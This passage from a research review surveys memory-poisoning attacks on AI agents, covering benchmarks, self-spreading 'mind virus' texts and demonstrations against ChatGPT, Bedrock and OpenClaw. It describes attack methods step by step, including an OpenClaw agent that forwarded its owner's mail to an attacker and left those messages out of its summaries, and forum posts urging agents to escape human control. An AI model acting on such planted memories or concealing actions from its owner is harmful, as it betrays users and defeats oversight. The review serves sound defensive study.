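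GPT-5.5 is the only model that both studies attacked in their main tests, and it saved almost everything in one of them. If the early trials on coding agents included GPT-5.5, its safety training can't be the reason those trials failed, so the attack or the surrounding software must have made the difference.

Agents also treat the two kinds of memory differently. A chat assistant has a tool for recording short facts about the user, so saving one more is routine. A coding agent has to edit a file of standing rules for a project, which is a bigger step. But agents do make such edits when the change looks like part of the job. In the MemHarmBench tests, Claude Code kept most of the attacker's rules when the user's task asked it to adopt a workflow convention, and the OpenClaw agent with the four emails changed a profile file without any such task.

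How a document is presented to the model may matter just as much. Pulipaka and colleagues tried to copy the way each company's product does this, using leaked system prompts and the assistants' own descriptions of what they could see. In these copies, Claude receives a document inside labelled tags, and Gemini receives it with a file name and type. GPT receives plain text with no visible markers around it, so it has the least to help it tell the document from the user's words. The memory instructions also differ. Claude's include a warning that stored memories may be malicious, while for Gemini the researchers had to supply a simple memory tool of their own.

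To separate the model's effect from this software's, the researchers ran the models in each other's set-ups. GPT-5.5 saved nearly everything in the GPT-style set-up but less in the Claude-style and Gemini-style ones. Sonnet remained comparatively resistant to action goals even in the more permissive set-ups. Much of GPT-5.5's weakness therefore came from its set-up, while at least some of Sonnet's resistance probably came from training. The defence tests also suggest that both the model and the software matter, since adding instructions to the system prompt changed some models' write rates enormously and others' very little. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a broader study of agent designs, similarly traces memory poisoning to nine weaknesses across the model's abilities, the system prompt and the agent's architecture.

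The write rates therefore depend on the whole product. A company could make an earlier rate obsolete by changing how it displays documents, without changing the model. The swap test varied only chat set-ups, however, so it can't show how much of the contrast with coding agents comes from their files and how much from the weaker attack.

### Newer models

Pulipaka and colleagues ran their experiments on models from spring 2026 or earlier. In the MemHarmBench tests, Claude Haiku 5.5, a later model, still often carried instructions from web pages into new sessions. Two other studies of newer models examine what happens once harmful text is in memory.

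Yang and colleagues found that wording still made a large difference with GPT-5.6 Luna. When a later session retrieved their plain planted text, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 14% to 24% of tasks, depending on the memory system. With text that another model had revised for this purpose, the range was 29% to 64%. The revised text also worked on three models that were not involved in revising it. With four of the five memory systems, at least part of the plain text got into memory in 98% or more of runs. This is little evidence of how cautious Luna was, because the software passed the record of each session to the memory system automatically.

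*Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. It tested whether a malicious project file would make Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, and the open-source agent OpenCode with Qwen and DeepSeek models, write code that passes its tests but contains a security hole. Across 36 tasks, the effect on the share of secure solutions ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 6, with no consistent pattern. Eight points is only about three tasks, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but it found nothing close to the 80% and 90% rates for installing a named old library. Perhaps agents find it easier to follow a command to install something than a rule that should make code less secure in general.

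The two agents differed much more in what they told the developer. Claude Code named the memory file in about two thirds of its final messages, while OpenCode mentioned it almost only in its reasoning trace, which is separate from the message the developer reads. Agents sometimes wrote vulnerable code even after flagging the file as an attack.

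## How does the design of the memory change what survives?

An agent that has read the forum post about the login library may keep the whole post, a sentence about it, or nothing. This depends partly on the post and the model, and partly on whether the developer built the memory to keep raw records (full logs of past runs) or to consolidate them into summaries or lists of facts.

A raw record reliably preserves a planted instruction, but it also preserves the evidence of where the text came from. In principle, consolidation could weaken an attack by dropping the instruction, or make the instruction look more trustworthy by dropping only its source.

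### Raw records of web tasks

Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*, tested web-browsing agents that keep raw records as memory. They built about 280 pairs of tasks on local copies of a shop, a classifieds site and a Reddit-like forum. In one pair, the user asks the agent to buy a guitar in the shop and later to look for reviews of it on the forum. Text planted on the shop page tells the agent to open a certain link once it is on the forum. Depending on the site, the link would post a favourable review or add the attacker's product to an order. When the second task begins, the agent's context already holds the full log of the first, laid out as earlier turns of the same conversation.

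In some tests, the researchers also made the sites malfunction by dropping the agent's clicks or garbling what it typed. With planted text written for an agent facing these faults, the attack's success rate rose from 3.6% to 32.5% for GPT-5-mini and from 6.4% to 23.4% for GPT-5.2. Perhaps an agent whose clicks keep failing tries other routes, including the one in the planted text.

GPT-5.2 was vulnerable even when the websites were working normally. Planted text posing as a system message worked on it in 22.3% of cases, while a blunter instruction worked in 1.8%. Repeating the user's real objective at every step didn't help. On GPT-5-mini, the fake system message worked in only 2.5% of cases and the blunt instruction in 4.6%, so website malfunctions do seem to have made the difference for that model.

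The rates also varied with what the attacker wanted. On malfunctioning sites, GPT-5-mini posted the review in 53.4% of cases but followed the purchase link in only 13.1% on the classifieds site and 26.9% in the shop. Zou and colleagues suggest that agents are readier to post a review because less is at stake. But GPT-5.2 posted the review in only 9.5% of cases and followed the purchase link in over 31%, so this explanation can't hold for every model.

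### Why per-site permissions may not help

A developer can limit an agent to the sites that its current task needs. While the agent is shopping, this rule would block an instruction to post on the forum. But the planted text contains no instruction to act during the shopping task, and in full runs the agents acted on it early in less than 1% of cases. It takes effect later, when the user has sent the agent to the forum and the agent has permission to post there. The rule allows the post because it only checks whether the agent may act on the current site, not whether the reason for the action came from a different site it visited earlier.

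This argument is sound, but Zou and colleagues base it on how such permissions work and didn't test it on a permission system. It also applies only to permissions tied to specific sites. A rule that the user must confirm every purchase would still apply on the later site, whatever had prompted the agent to buy.

### What the web-agent figures assume

For their main results, Zou and colleagues took logs of clean runs, inserted the planted text into the relevant page and loaded the log into the second task, rather than letting the agent find the text by browsing. They paired tasks on similar subjects so that a real memory index would plausibly have retrieved the log, but they didn't run one. The 32.5% and 23.4% therefore measure how often the agent used the text when it was already in memory and in context.

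To check this shortcut, the researchers also let several models complete the first task themselves. The agents saw the planted text in 59% to 78% of those runs. GPT-OSS-120B, the most susceptible model in this comparison, then followed a blunt instruction in 13.5% of all cases, compared with 19.5% with constructed logs. Among cases where it had seen the text, the rate was 17.9%, close to the rate with constructed logs. The comparison didn't include GPT-5.2 or malfunctioning sites, so it doesn't confirm the two highest results.

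A raw log is also long, so a model may miss one sentence in it. When Zou and colleagues told models to find the fake system message in a full log, GPT-5.2 found it every time, GPT-5-mini in 42.5% of cases and GPT-OSS-120B in 6.7%. They conclude that GPT-OSS-120B resists the attack mainly because it loses track of long contexts. But it followed the message in 14.5% of cases, about twice as often as it found the message when told to look, so the test must understate what the model takes in. They acknowledge that empty replies may have lowered the score.

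All of these tests used unprocessed logs. Zou and colleagues leave open whether a summary would have removed the planted text.

### Five memory systems compared

In the MemoryDojo tests, Yang and colleagues ran the same attacks through five systems that process what they store. The benchmark has 155 sequences of tasks. In 93 of them, the agent does only one kind of work, such as banking or travel. Another 31 mix four kinds of work, and the last 31 use the same mixed tasks but start with a memory full of ordinary conversation.

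The five systems fall at different points between a raw log and a list of facts. A-MEM writes each session as a note, often with much of the original text, and links it to related notes. Memora extracts facts but keeps the session they came from and can return both. Letta always supplies a small core memory to the model and also has searchable archives. Mem0 keeps only extracted facts. Graphiti stores the full session and a network of entities and relations, but its search returns only the relations.

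The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna on sequences that contain only one kind of work. The first three columns of figures are for plain planted text, and the last is for planted text revised to work in later sessions.

| System | Text found in memory | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, revised text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
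| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

The first column counts exact copies, rewordings that keep the meaning, and fragments. By this measure, only Mem0 lost much of the planted text when saving to memory, probably because the model that extracts its facts left some of it out. Graphiti lost it later. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the planted text exactly, but the relations it returned for the next task didn't include it. A security reviewer who checked only the stored memory would have rated Graphiti as badly as A-MEM.

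The systems that returned most of the original session text were the most exposed to plain attacks. A-MEM and Memora also stayed highly exposed when the researchers repeated the revised attack with three other models. Graphiti was the least affected on all four models. But the model also made a large difference. With GPT-5.4-mini, Graphiti retrieved planted text in 38.1% of later tasks, but the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 0.3%. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta supplied planted text in every later task, and the agent followed it in 15.1%.

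These results compare whole products, so they don't isolate the effect of consolidation. A-MEM returns up to five notes, each of which may contain most of a session, while Graphiti returns ten short relations and Mem0 returns twenty facts. A version of A-MEM that returned a single note might look much safer but be less useful.

Some evidence supports that trade-off. After the sequences that began with a long conversation history, Yang and colleagues asked the agents a question about that history. Agents with A-MEM and Memora answered correctly 77% and 75% of the time, compared with 64% to 70% for the other three systems. A-MEM and Memora also retrieved the planted text most often. The ranking is rough because there were only 31 different questions, but a memory that preserves the user's words well would plausibly preserve planted text too.

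### Persistence and propagation

Planted text can reach a later session in two ways, which Yang and colleagues call persistence and propagation. In persistence, the later session retrieves an entry from the session in which the agent first read the text. In propagation, it retrieves an entry that a later write created or contaminated.

Letta always supplies its core memory to the agent, so an entry there reaches the agent without a search having to match it to the task. In one run with the revised text, Letta saved an instruction about sending an email after the first session, placing it in both its archive and its core memory. Before session 20, the same core entry was at the top of the material that Letta supplied to the agent.

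In A-MEM, an injection can propagate from one note to another. Suppose the agent retrieves the contaminated note during an unrelated task and does what the attacker wanted. A-MEM then writes a note about that task, including the unwanted action, and a later search can find the new note even if it misses the original. Because the benchmark software leaves retrieved memories out of each session's record, the planted text spreads only if the agent acts on it or repeats it, or if the memory system works it into another entry.

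Of the sessions that retrieved any planted material, 18% to 40% retrieved at least one such descendant with the plain text, depending on the system, and 37% to 63% did with the revised text. Most of these sessions also retrieved the original, and descendants were retrieved without it in at most 18% of cases. Deleting the original entry after a few weeks could therefore leave working copies behind.

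Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries with the same message make it look like an established practice, so the agent is more likely to follow it. This is plausible, and in other tests coding agents have treated their own earlier bad code as a precedent. But the repeated entries may also be a result of the agent following the planted text, since an agent that follows it more often will record doing so more often. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by deleting those records during a run and checking whether the attack weakens.

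Memora can bring back planted text by a less obvious route. In one run, its search returned 12 harmless facts, but one of them linked to the session in which the agent had read the planted text, and Memora added that whole session to the context. A system whose search returns only harmless facts can therefore still return the raw record they link to.

### Timing and a crowded memory

Letta's results varied more than any other system's, apparently because they depend heavily on whether the planted text enters the core memory. The revised text affected 46.3% of later tasks when the attack came in the first session, with the memory still empty. The figure fell to 6.7% when Yang and colleagues moved the attack to the middle of the sequence, and it was zero after about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation. The researchers suggest that Letta may promote less new material when its core memory already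 has useful content.

The other systems changed less when the attack came halfway through, and Mem0's rate rose slightly, from 21.0% to 25.0%. With a history of ordinary conversation, the planted text still affected about 5% of later tasks in A-MEM and Memora. Although that share is low, the agent with Memora carried out the attacker's aim at least once in 45.2% of those runs.

In the mixed sequences without a prior history, which had up to 60 sessions, Letta was the only system whose rate didn't decline over time. It was still about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions after the attack. In all five systems, planted text mostly affected the kind of task the attacker had targeted. Letta's agents followed it in 38.1% of those tasks and 6.4% of the others, while Graphiti's agents never followed it in other tasks.

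### How entries get written

Outside this benchmark, agents write to memory in several ways, which *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* sorts into four channels. The first is an explicit instruction to save something, and the second is compaction. In the third, the system prompt sets a general policy, such as saving anything relevant, and the model judges what meets it. In the fourth, the agent turns a completed task into a reusable procedure, or skill.

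The study's benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 cases covering six kinds of attack on these channels. The researchers ran them on OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the open model GPT-OSS-120B. They first checked whether the attacker's content had entered persistent memory, then asked a related question in a new session and checked whether the answer reflected that content. OpenClaw doesn't create skills in this way, so one row applies only to Hermes.

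| Attack | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: used, if written | Hermes: written | Hermes: used, if written |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Instruction to save | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Instruction that waits for the user's assent | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact that fits the saving policy | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
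| Invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Harmful step in a new skill | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging over the five attacks that both agents support gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 44% for Hermes. Both agents used the same model, so the difference must come from their software and prompts. Hermes has a broader policy on what to save. It also condenses its memory at a limit of only 2,200 characters, which an attacker can easily reach, and puts saved memory into the system prompt at the start of each session.

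The researchers attribute OpenClaw's lower use rates to the fact that it loads memory only when the agent runs a search. That fits entries in its older daily notes but not entries in MEMORY.md, which loads without a search. The use rate may therefore depend a good deal on where OpenClaw wrote each entry, which the averages don't show.

The false fact most resembles an ordinary forum post because it contains no command. OpenClaw saved it in about 8% of cases and used it in about 0.5% of all cases. Hermes saved it in nearly two thirds of cases and used it in 27% of all cases. This difference is a good reason not to generalise from OpenClaw to other agents, even when they run the same model.

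Compaction did little to filter out the attack. The attacker repeats a claim, verbatim or in paraphrase, and the summarising model treats the repetition as a sign of importance. Schuster and colleagues found a similar effect when models chose between conflicting sources. A forum thread in which ten accounts name the same library version might therefore survive compaction better than one careful post that names a different version.

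Skills could also make a harmful step harder to remove over time. Hermes revises skills as it uses them and treats steps that ran without an error as sound, so later steps may come to depend on the attacker's step. The researchers describe this as a weakness of the design, but they tested only one later use and didn't measure how a skill changes over many revisions.

MPBench is a limited guide to real exposure. It uses a single model, and in the email, Slack and web-browsing cases it puts the planted content straight into the context, labelled as external data, so the agent doesn't have to find it with a tool.

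### Entries that are harmful only in combination

Memory systems usually check each entry separately, when they write it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can miss an attack. One entry might record that a company has two servers for publishing software, another that the newer one is faster, and a third might give the newer server's address. Each looks like an ordinary fact about the workplace. But if the address belongs to the attacker and the agent retrieves all three entries, it may decide on its own to send the company's software there.

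The researchers tested 1,227 cases on ten models, from small open ones to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Without any defence, the later answer matched the attacker's aim in 45.4% of cases with a single openly harmful entry, 51.7% with a combination of entries, and 76.7% with an entry that matters only in a particular situation, such as an end-of-month report. GPT-5 had the highest overall rate, at 66.9%.

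To find out whether the entries really worked together, Gao and colleagues removed them from the retrieved set and measured how much the answer changed. If Δ*ᵢ* is the change after removing entry *i*, and Δ*ᵢⱼ* the change after removing both *i* and *j*, the interaction between them is

Ω*ᵢⱼ* = Δ*ᵢ* + Δ*ⱼ* − Δ*ᵢⱼ*.

If the agent makes the mistake only when it has both entries, removing either one restores the correct answer, and removing both achieves no more. If a full return to the correct answer counts as a change of 1, then Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If each entry did separate damage, the changes would add up and Ω would be 0. The measured average was 0.176, which points to a partial interaction. Removing the whole group of planted entries turned 88.9% of the harmful answers into correct ones.

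An attack split into several parts depends on the memory system retrieving all of them together. In tests with checks on what entered memory, the parts passed the checks but the system failed to retrieve them all in 38.6% of cases. When it did retrieve them all, they caused the harmful answer 83.6% of the time. This suggests that a search returning only a few entries offers some accidental protection, while a notes file loaded in full would bring the parts together in every session.

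Gao and colleagues also compared three forms of memory directly. Chunks of text stored intact were the most vulnerable, and a store of separate facts was the least. Summarised notes weakened the planted content somewhat. The results in MemoryDojo follow broadly the same pattern. Because the two studies used different systems and attacks, their agreement is fairly good evidence that breaking text into facts makes planted content less effective on average. It doesn't make an agent safe, as Mem0's 21.0% with revised text shows.

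### From one agent to another

Content in one agent's memory can also spread to agents with other owners. If the developer's agent posts on the forum that it uses the vulnerable version of the library, other agents may read the post and save it too. Gao and colleagues found that content from tools or other agents had more effect than the same kind of content from a user, so false memories may spread particularly effectively from agent to agent.

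In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of spread using text designed for it. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads agents who adopt it to pass it on. They used a language model to write and repeatedly revise the texts, keeping the versions that spread best.

In the researchers' main test of memory, two agents met, exchanged messages and then lost their context. Each agent had its own files, including an editable SOUL.md in the system prompt, as in OpenClaw. Each agent that adopted the virus then met a fresh one, forming a chain. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its files contained both the virus's content and directions likely to make the agent spread it in its next session.

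If an infected agent meets *n* others and passes the virus on with probability *p* each time, it infects *np* of them on average, so the number of infected agents grows when *np* > 1. Agents that had saved the virus in SOUL.md infected the next agent in 55% of meetings, so two meetings each would be enough for growth. Agents that had saved it in another file did so in only 17% of meetings and would need about six.

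This gap came from the agents carrying the virus, not the recipients. Agents that had the virus in another file failed to pass it on in 68% of meetings, often because they never mentioned it after waking up. The rate was 23% for agents that had it in SOUL.md. Memory that loads automatically thus makes an agent more likely to spread an injection as well as more susceptible to it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) also treats automatically loaded memory as a carrier between agents, based on controlled tests. However, Papadopoulos and colleagues let the agents choose where to save the text, so those that kept it out of SOUL.md may have been less committed to it in the first place.

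In the chains, broad ideologies often changed as each agent retold them. One that began by praising American dominance ended as a remark about the agents' dependence on Linux and a type of processor, but it kept spreading. The versions that lasted best included an instruction to copy the text exactly. The difference between raw and reworded memory therefore also appears when text passes between agents, and the revision process favoured texts that got agents to store them word for word.

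Texts that asked for an action, such as creating a file with an advertisement, deleting a user's files or running an unknown install script, spread steadily along the chain. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were about equally susceptible, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. When Sonnet started with the virus in its SOUL.md, it removed the text and warned the other agent. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to SOUL.md stopped nearly all infections in susceptible models.

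The researchers also put one infected agent into a team of six that shared a coding project. Harmless causes such as whale welfare spread among agents running most of the models tested. The idea that AI should dominate people spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. When the infected agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to convince the others, the virus rarely spread beyond that teammate.

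These conditions favoured the virus because the agents in the chain had little else to do, could exchange ten or more messages, and could edit part of their own system prompt. Giving them a task reduced the spread, mostly because infected agents worked on their project files and didn't pass the message on. When the researchers made the virus travel through posts on a local copy of Moltbook, all but one version failed. Other posts diluted the virus, and the agents were more suspicious of social media than of direct messages. The version that had moderate success got the agent to run a script that overwrote SOUL.md. This is closer to an ordinary computer virus than to persuasion.

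A false claim about a library contains no instruction to copy it, so it would spread only if agents repeated it in the normal course of their work. These experiments don't measure how often that happens. An attacker on a public forum has little need for such copying, because they can reach the same readers by posting the claim many times. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect copying to matter more inside companies, where only a few agents read anything from outside and a claim may have to pass through several conversations to reach the agent with access to payments.

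## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

Researchers have carried out the whole attack on themselves, using publicly available products. Companies have also tried to plant recommendations in the memories of other people's AI assistants, though by a somewhat different method. But a limited search of news and web coverage up to early December 2026 found no confirmed case in which content an agent had read harmed a real user in a later session.

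### ChatGPT's memory

The best-known demonstration came in 2024, soon after OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory. In May, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that a website could get ChatGPT to save false memories. OpenAI closed the report, treating it as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. In June, he sent a demonstration with a more serious outcome, which he later described in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red.

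Rehberger had combined the new memory with an older weakness. ChatGPT could display images from outside servers, and the request for an image could carry text from the conversation to whoever ran the server. OpenAI had partly fixed this in December 2023 with a check on web addresses, but only in the web version. The iPhone app still had the weakness, and so did the Android and Mac apps when they came out. In the demonstration, a user of the Mac app asks ChatGPT about an untrusted page, and text on the page causes ChatGPT to save an instruction to its memory. From then on, the app uses invisible images to send the attacker everything the user types and every reply, including in new conversations.

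OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024, but the fix only stopped the leak. Rehberger wrote at the time that a website or document could still make ChatGPT store arbitrary memories. OpenAI's two responses suggest that it regarded the leak as the vulnerability and the false memory as a kind of model error. By that standard, a note recommending the wrong login library would probably not have counted as a security problem, because it leaks nothing.

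Other companies later planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory by different routes. By December 2024, when the security company Tenable first contacted OpenAI about its findings, ChatGPT was handing its browsing to a separate model that couldn't see the user's memories. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* reports that this model could still pass instructions to ChatGPT in its answer. Tenable could plant memories and extract them, and had no fix to report when it wrote the advisory. It noted that an attacker could put the instructions in comments on popular sites, much like the forum post in the running example. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the instructions came from a shared file, and the memory they left made ChatGPT leak sensitive data before answering each question.

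These demonstrations prove that the path existed in a very widely used product. They don't give a success rate, since a demonstration only has to work once. The live-site trials by Pulipaka and colleagues come closer to measuring one, but they used attacks that had already worked in copies of the products.

### A travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested a different kind of memory, one that is saved automatically. *When AI Remembers Too Much* describes a travel assistant built with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. The assistant could book and cancel trips and read web pages. When a session ends or times out, Bedrock has a model summarise it and adds the summary to the system instructions of the user's later sessions. Developers can keep these memories for up to 365 days.

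The attacker in the test had no access to the assistant and had to persuade the user to give the assistant a link. The assistant fetched the page, which contained text invisible to human visitors, and gave an ordinary answer. The hidden text was aimed at the model that would summarize the session, so the conversation showed no sign of it. That model recorded the attacker's instructions as if they had been one of the session's topics. When the user came back several days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and also sent the details to the attacker's server, using the same tool it used to read web pages.

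Unit 42 blames the attack on the general problem of prompt injection, not on a vulnerability in the Bedrock platform, which worked as Amazon had designed it. The researchers used Amazon's default prompts but left its optional filter, Bedrock Guardrails, switched off. Amazon replied that the filter's prompt-attack setting protects against this effectively. Unit 42 accepts that Amazon's built-in protections can stop this particular attack, but gives no figures for a run with them switched on. The researchers built the assistant themselves, so the test shows what could happen if a developer enabled memory without the filter, but not how many developers have done so.

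### An inbox attack on OpenClaw

A test from April 2026 is more worrying because the agent recognised the attacks and still ended up obeying the attacker. In *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering*, Walsh sent hostile emails to an account that an OpenClaw agent running GPT-5.4 summarised every hour. OpenClaw labels email text as untrusted. The agent often told its user that a message looked like an injection attempt, and none of the direct attacks worked.

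But the agent also kept daily notes, and claims from the emails appeared there without the warnings. Walsh then sent a few emails over several days repeating a false claim about who owned an email address. Without waiting for OpenClaw's dreaming process, the scheduled job that summarised the mail copied this claim directly into MEMORY.md and USER.md, which load in every run. After that, the agent treated emails from the address as instructions from its owner. It changed its own script to forward all incoming mail to the attacker, and it left the attacker's messages out of the summaries.

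Walsh could read the agent's logs and see why his first commands had failed, which a real attacker couldn't do. The owner would also have received hourly summaries containing warnings, but when Walsh played the victim, the warnings reassured him because the agent seemed to be dealing with the problem. His company sells security software, and he reports one successful set-up without a success rate. The result is still relevant to the measurements in earlier sections, because a model can refuse every instruction it reads and score perfectly on a test of direct attacks while accumulating the attacker's claims in its notes.

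### Companies that tried it on the public

All of these researchers attacked their own accounts. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were trying to plant recommendations for themselves in other people's assistants. Its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts written to influence an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies, including a security vendor, in 14 industries, among them finance, health and legal services.

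The prompts were inside links, typically behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website. The button opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page, as the visitor expects, but also to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also included whole passages of marketing copy. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including ready-made code and website plugins, whose makers advertise them as a way to build a presence in AI memory.

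This is closer to direct injection than to content an agent finds on its own. An outsider writes the words, but the assistant receives them as a message from its user, and in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests even Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved most false memories about users when its user asked. The visitor could notice the message, because it appears in the chat, but somebody who has just clicked a button for a summary has little reason to read it. Microsoft also lists hidden text in documents and web pages as a way into memory, but the trend it observed used links.

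The figures count attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved anything, or whether anybody received worse advice as a result. It tried the method on a made-up website and found the site among an assistant's saved memories afterwards, so the links could work. But it also says that their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported behaviours no longer occurred in its own Copilot. The article's accounts of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions and a small business ruined by cryptocurrency are hypothetical.

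Microsoft's findings are most useful as evidence of motive. Every case involved a real business rather than a criminal group, and the businesses apparently saw the practice as a form of search engine marketing. A company willing to hide a request behind a button might also hide one in the text of a page, where an agent would find it without anyone clicking, though Microsoft doesn't report any company doing this. Microsoft also makes the plausible but untested suggestion that an assistant that has learned to trust a site may extend that trust to the site's comment section, where anyone can write.

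### What was circulating on Moltbook

Agents have had the opportunity to read hostile text. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to label 44,376 Moltbook posts from the site's first days, up to January 31. The model classed 73% as safe, 6.7% as manipulative and 1.4% as malicious, a category that includes scams and leaks of private data. On a sample of 381 posts, its labels matched human coders' labels 92% of the time. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) followed the site until February 13 and found nearly the same malicious share, 1.5% of 228,684 posts. A security specialist checked those posts by hand.

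That small share still amounts to 3,378 posts in about two weeks. Some asked agents for passwords or access keys, and others told them to run commands or route their traffic through a stranger's server. The posts closest to a cross-session attack urged agents to download a file into their skills folder. Such a file could affect every later session, but as installed software rather than as a remembered claim. 10a Labs found much of the harmful material mixed in with normal discussion of how agents work. Long-term memory was the most common topic in the busiest threads, so an agent looking for advice about its own notes could easily have come across some of it.

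The percentage of posts that are harmful is a poor guide to what agents read. In *Humans welcome to observe*, the harmful share peaked at 67% in one hour on January 31. 10a Labs found that one account published the same message 4,999 times in one minute of that hour, which probably explains most of the peak. *Form Without Function* (2026) classifies 27.6% of about 2.5 million posts and comments as toxic, manipulative or malicious, but ten authors produced a fifth of that material. Those ten received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, so an agent that judged quality by votes would have had no warning.

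The studies also miss posts like the one this report began with. Their categories cover hostility, pressure and exploitation, so a friendly recommendation of a vulnerable library version would most likely count as safe. Nobody has measured how many such wrong or slanted claims were on the site.

There is also little evidence about what agents did with the hostile posts. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), who are not the group that ran the heartbeat tests, used pattern matching in *Agents in the Wild* to flag about 16,000 attacks among about 483,000 posts and comments. They classified only 3.7% of the attacks as prompt injection and 32% as social engineering, often urging agents to free themselves from human control. Of the replies to attack posts, 7.5% were defensive and 4.9% compliant. These figures can't show that an agent saved anything or acted on its owner's machine, because a compliant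 reply is only more text on the forum, and half of all posts got their first comment within 16 seconds, when the post was still in the agent's context. In one post, someone was already looking for agents that obey, using hidden text that asked any agent reading it to reply with a certain phrase.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found language that might prompt an action in 18.4% of 39,026 posts. Their word list included ordinary words such as "use" and "should", so the figure includes a lot of harmless advice. These posts drew more cautionary replies than others did, which could matter because threads with a comment expressing doubt misled far fewer agents in the heartbeat tests. Manik and Wang didn't know whether any agent carried out an instruction, and 10a Labs didn't try to measure whether the posts had compromised any agents.

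### The search for confirmed harm

News coverage of memory poisoning mostly explains what could happen. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, November 2026) quotes a threat intelligence specialist on the possible delay between planting a false fact and its effect. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covers a threat model from the security company Forcepoint, and Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* describes attacks assembled in memory from separate fragments. Researchers have measured mechanisms like these, but the accounts are hypothetical and come largely from companies that sell protection.

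OpenClaw has harmed people in simpler ways that don't depend on memory. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor with a machine-written summary, records that the agent deleted users' emails and files without being told to. It also describes a flaw that let a malicious website take over an agent running on the visitor's computer.

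The search that found no confirmed case was narrow. It consisted of a few queries of news and web pages, and did not include a systematic review of incident databases or of what followed Microsoft's report. A case may well be on record somewhere, perhaps in a company's private files.

### Why a case would be hard to trace

Suppose the developer with the login library is hacked and wants to know why. The install command is in the project's history, and the agent's notes include the claim that the installed version is ready for production. To connect that note to the forum, an investigator needs a copy of the post as it stood on Monday, a record that the agent read it, and a record that Thursday's session loaded the note. By then a moderator may have deleted the post. The note probably doesn't include its source, and if the agent reworded the claim, a search for the note's exact words won't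 find the post.

OpenClaw at least keeps transcripts on the owner's disk, so a patient investigator could reconstruct the path. Amazon offers developers logs of every prompt and reply, but a memory on Bedrock can last a year, so a company that deletes its logs after a month would lose the record of how an older memory was created. Cleaning up can also destroy evidence or leave damage behind. In Walsh's test, deleting the hostile emails removed the originals but left their claims in the daily notes. Clearing the memory would not have repaired the altered script, which would have kept forwarding mail with nothing left to show how it had been changed.

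Even a complete record may not show what caused such a mistake, because models also make them when memory plays no part, as Mao and colleagues found in their comparison. Researchers can rerun a task without the memory entry, but a victim would need the same model version and context to do that, and would first have to suspect the memory. Most people who get a poor recommendation will think the assistant simply made a mistake.

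The lack of confirmed cases is therefore stronger evidence against some kinds of harm than against others. Data theft leaves traces outside the agent, such as connections to an unfamiliar server, so if theft through memory were common, security teams would probably have found and published an example by now. A slanted recommendation leaves no such trace, and thousands of users could receive one without anyone reporting it. Attackers may also have had little need to use memory so far, since Walsh's method took days of preparation, while a malicious skill or a flaw in the agent's software gives them control immediately.

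## Can a harmful memory be stopped before it is written?

Stopping a harmful write avoids having to trace it later. Developers can try to do this by warning the model about outside content, marking that content, scanning it before the model reads it, monitoring the model's internal activity, checking each new memory entry, or asking the user.

A warning or marker only has to help the model identify who is asking it to save something, and a scanner has to recognise planted instructions in a document. A filter on new memory entries has a harder task, because the memory writer has often reduced the page to a plain sentence, from which the filter must determine whether saving it would do harm. Researchers have had much more success against planted instructions than against harmful notes.

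### Warnings and markers

Pulipaka and colleagues tested four defences on assistants that write memories with their own tool. One was a plain warning, a few lines at the end of the system prompt, to treat instructions in documents as data and not to update memory from outside content alone unless the user confirmed it.

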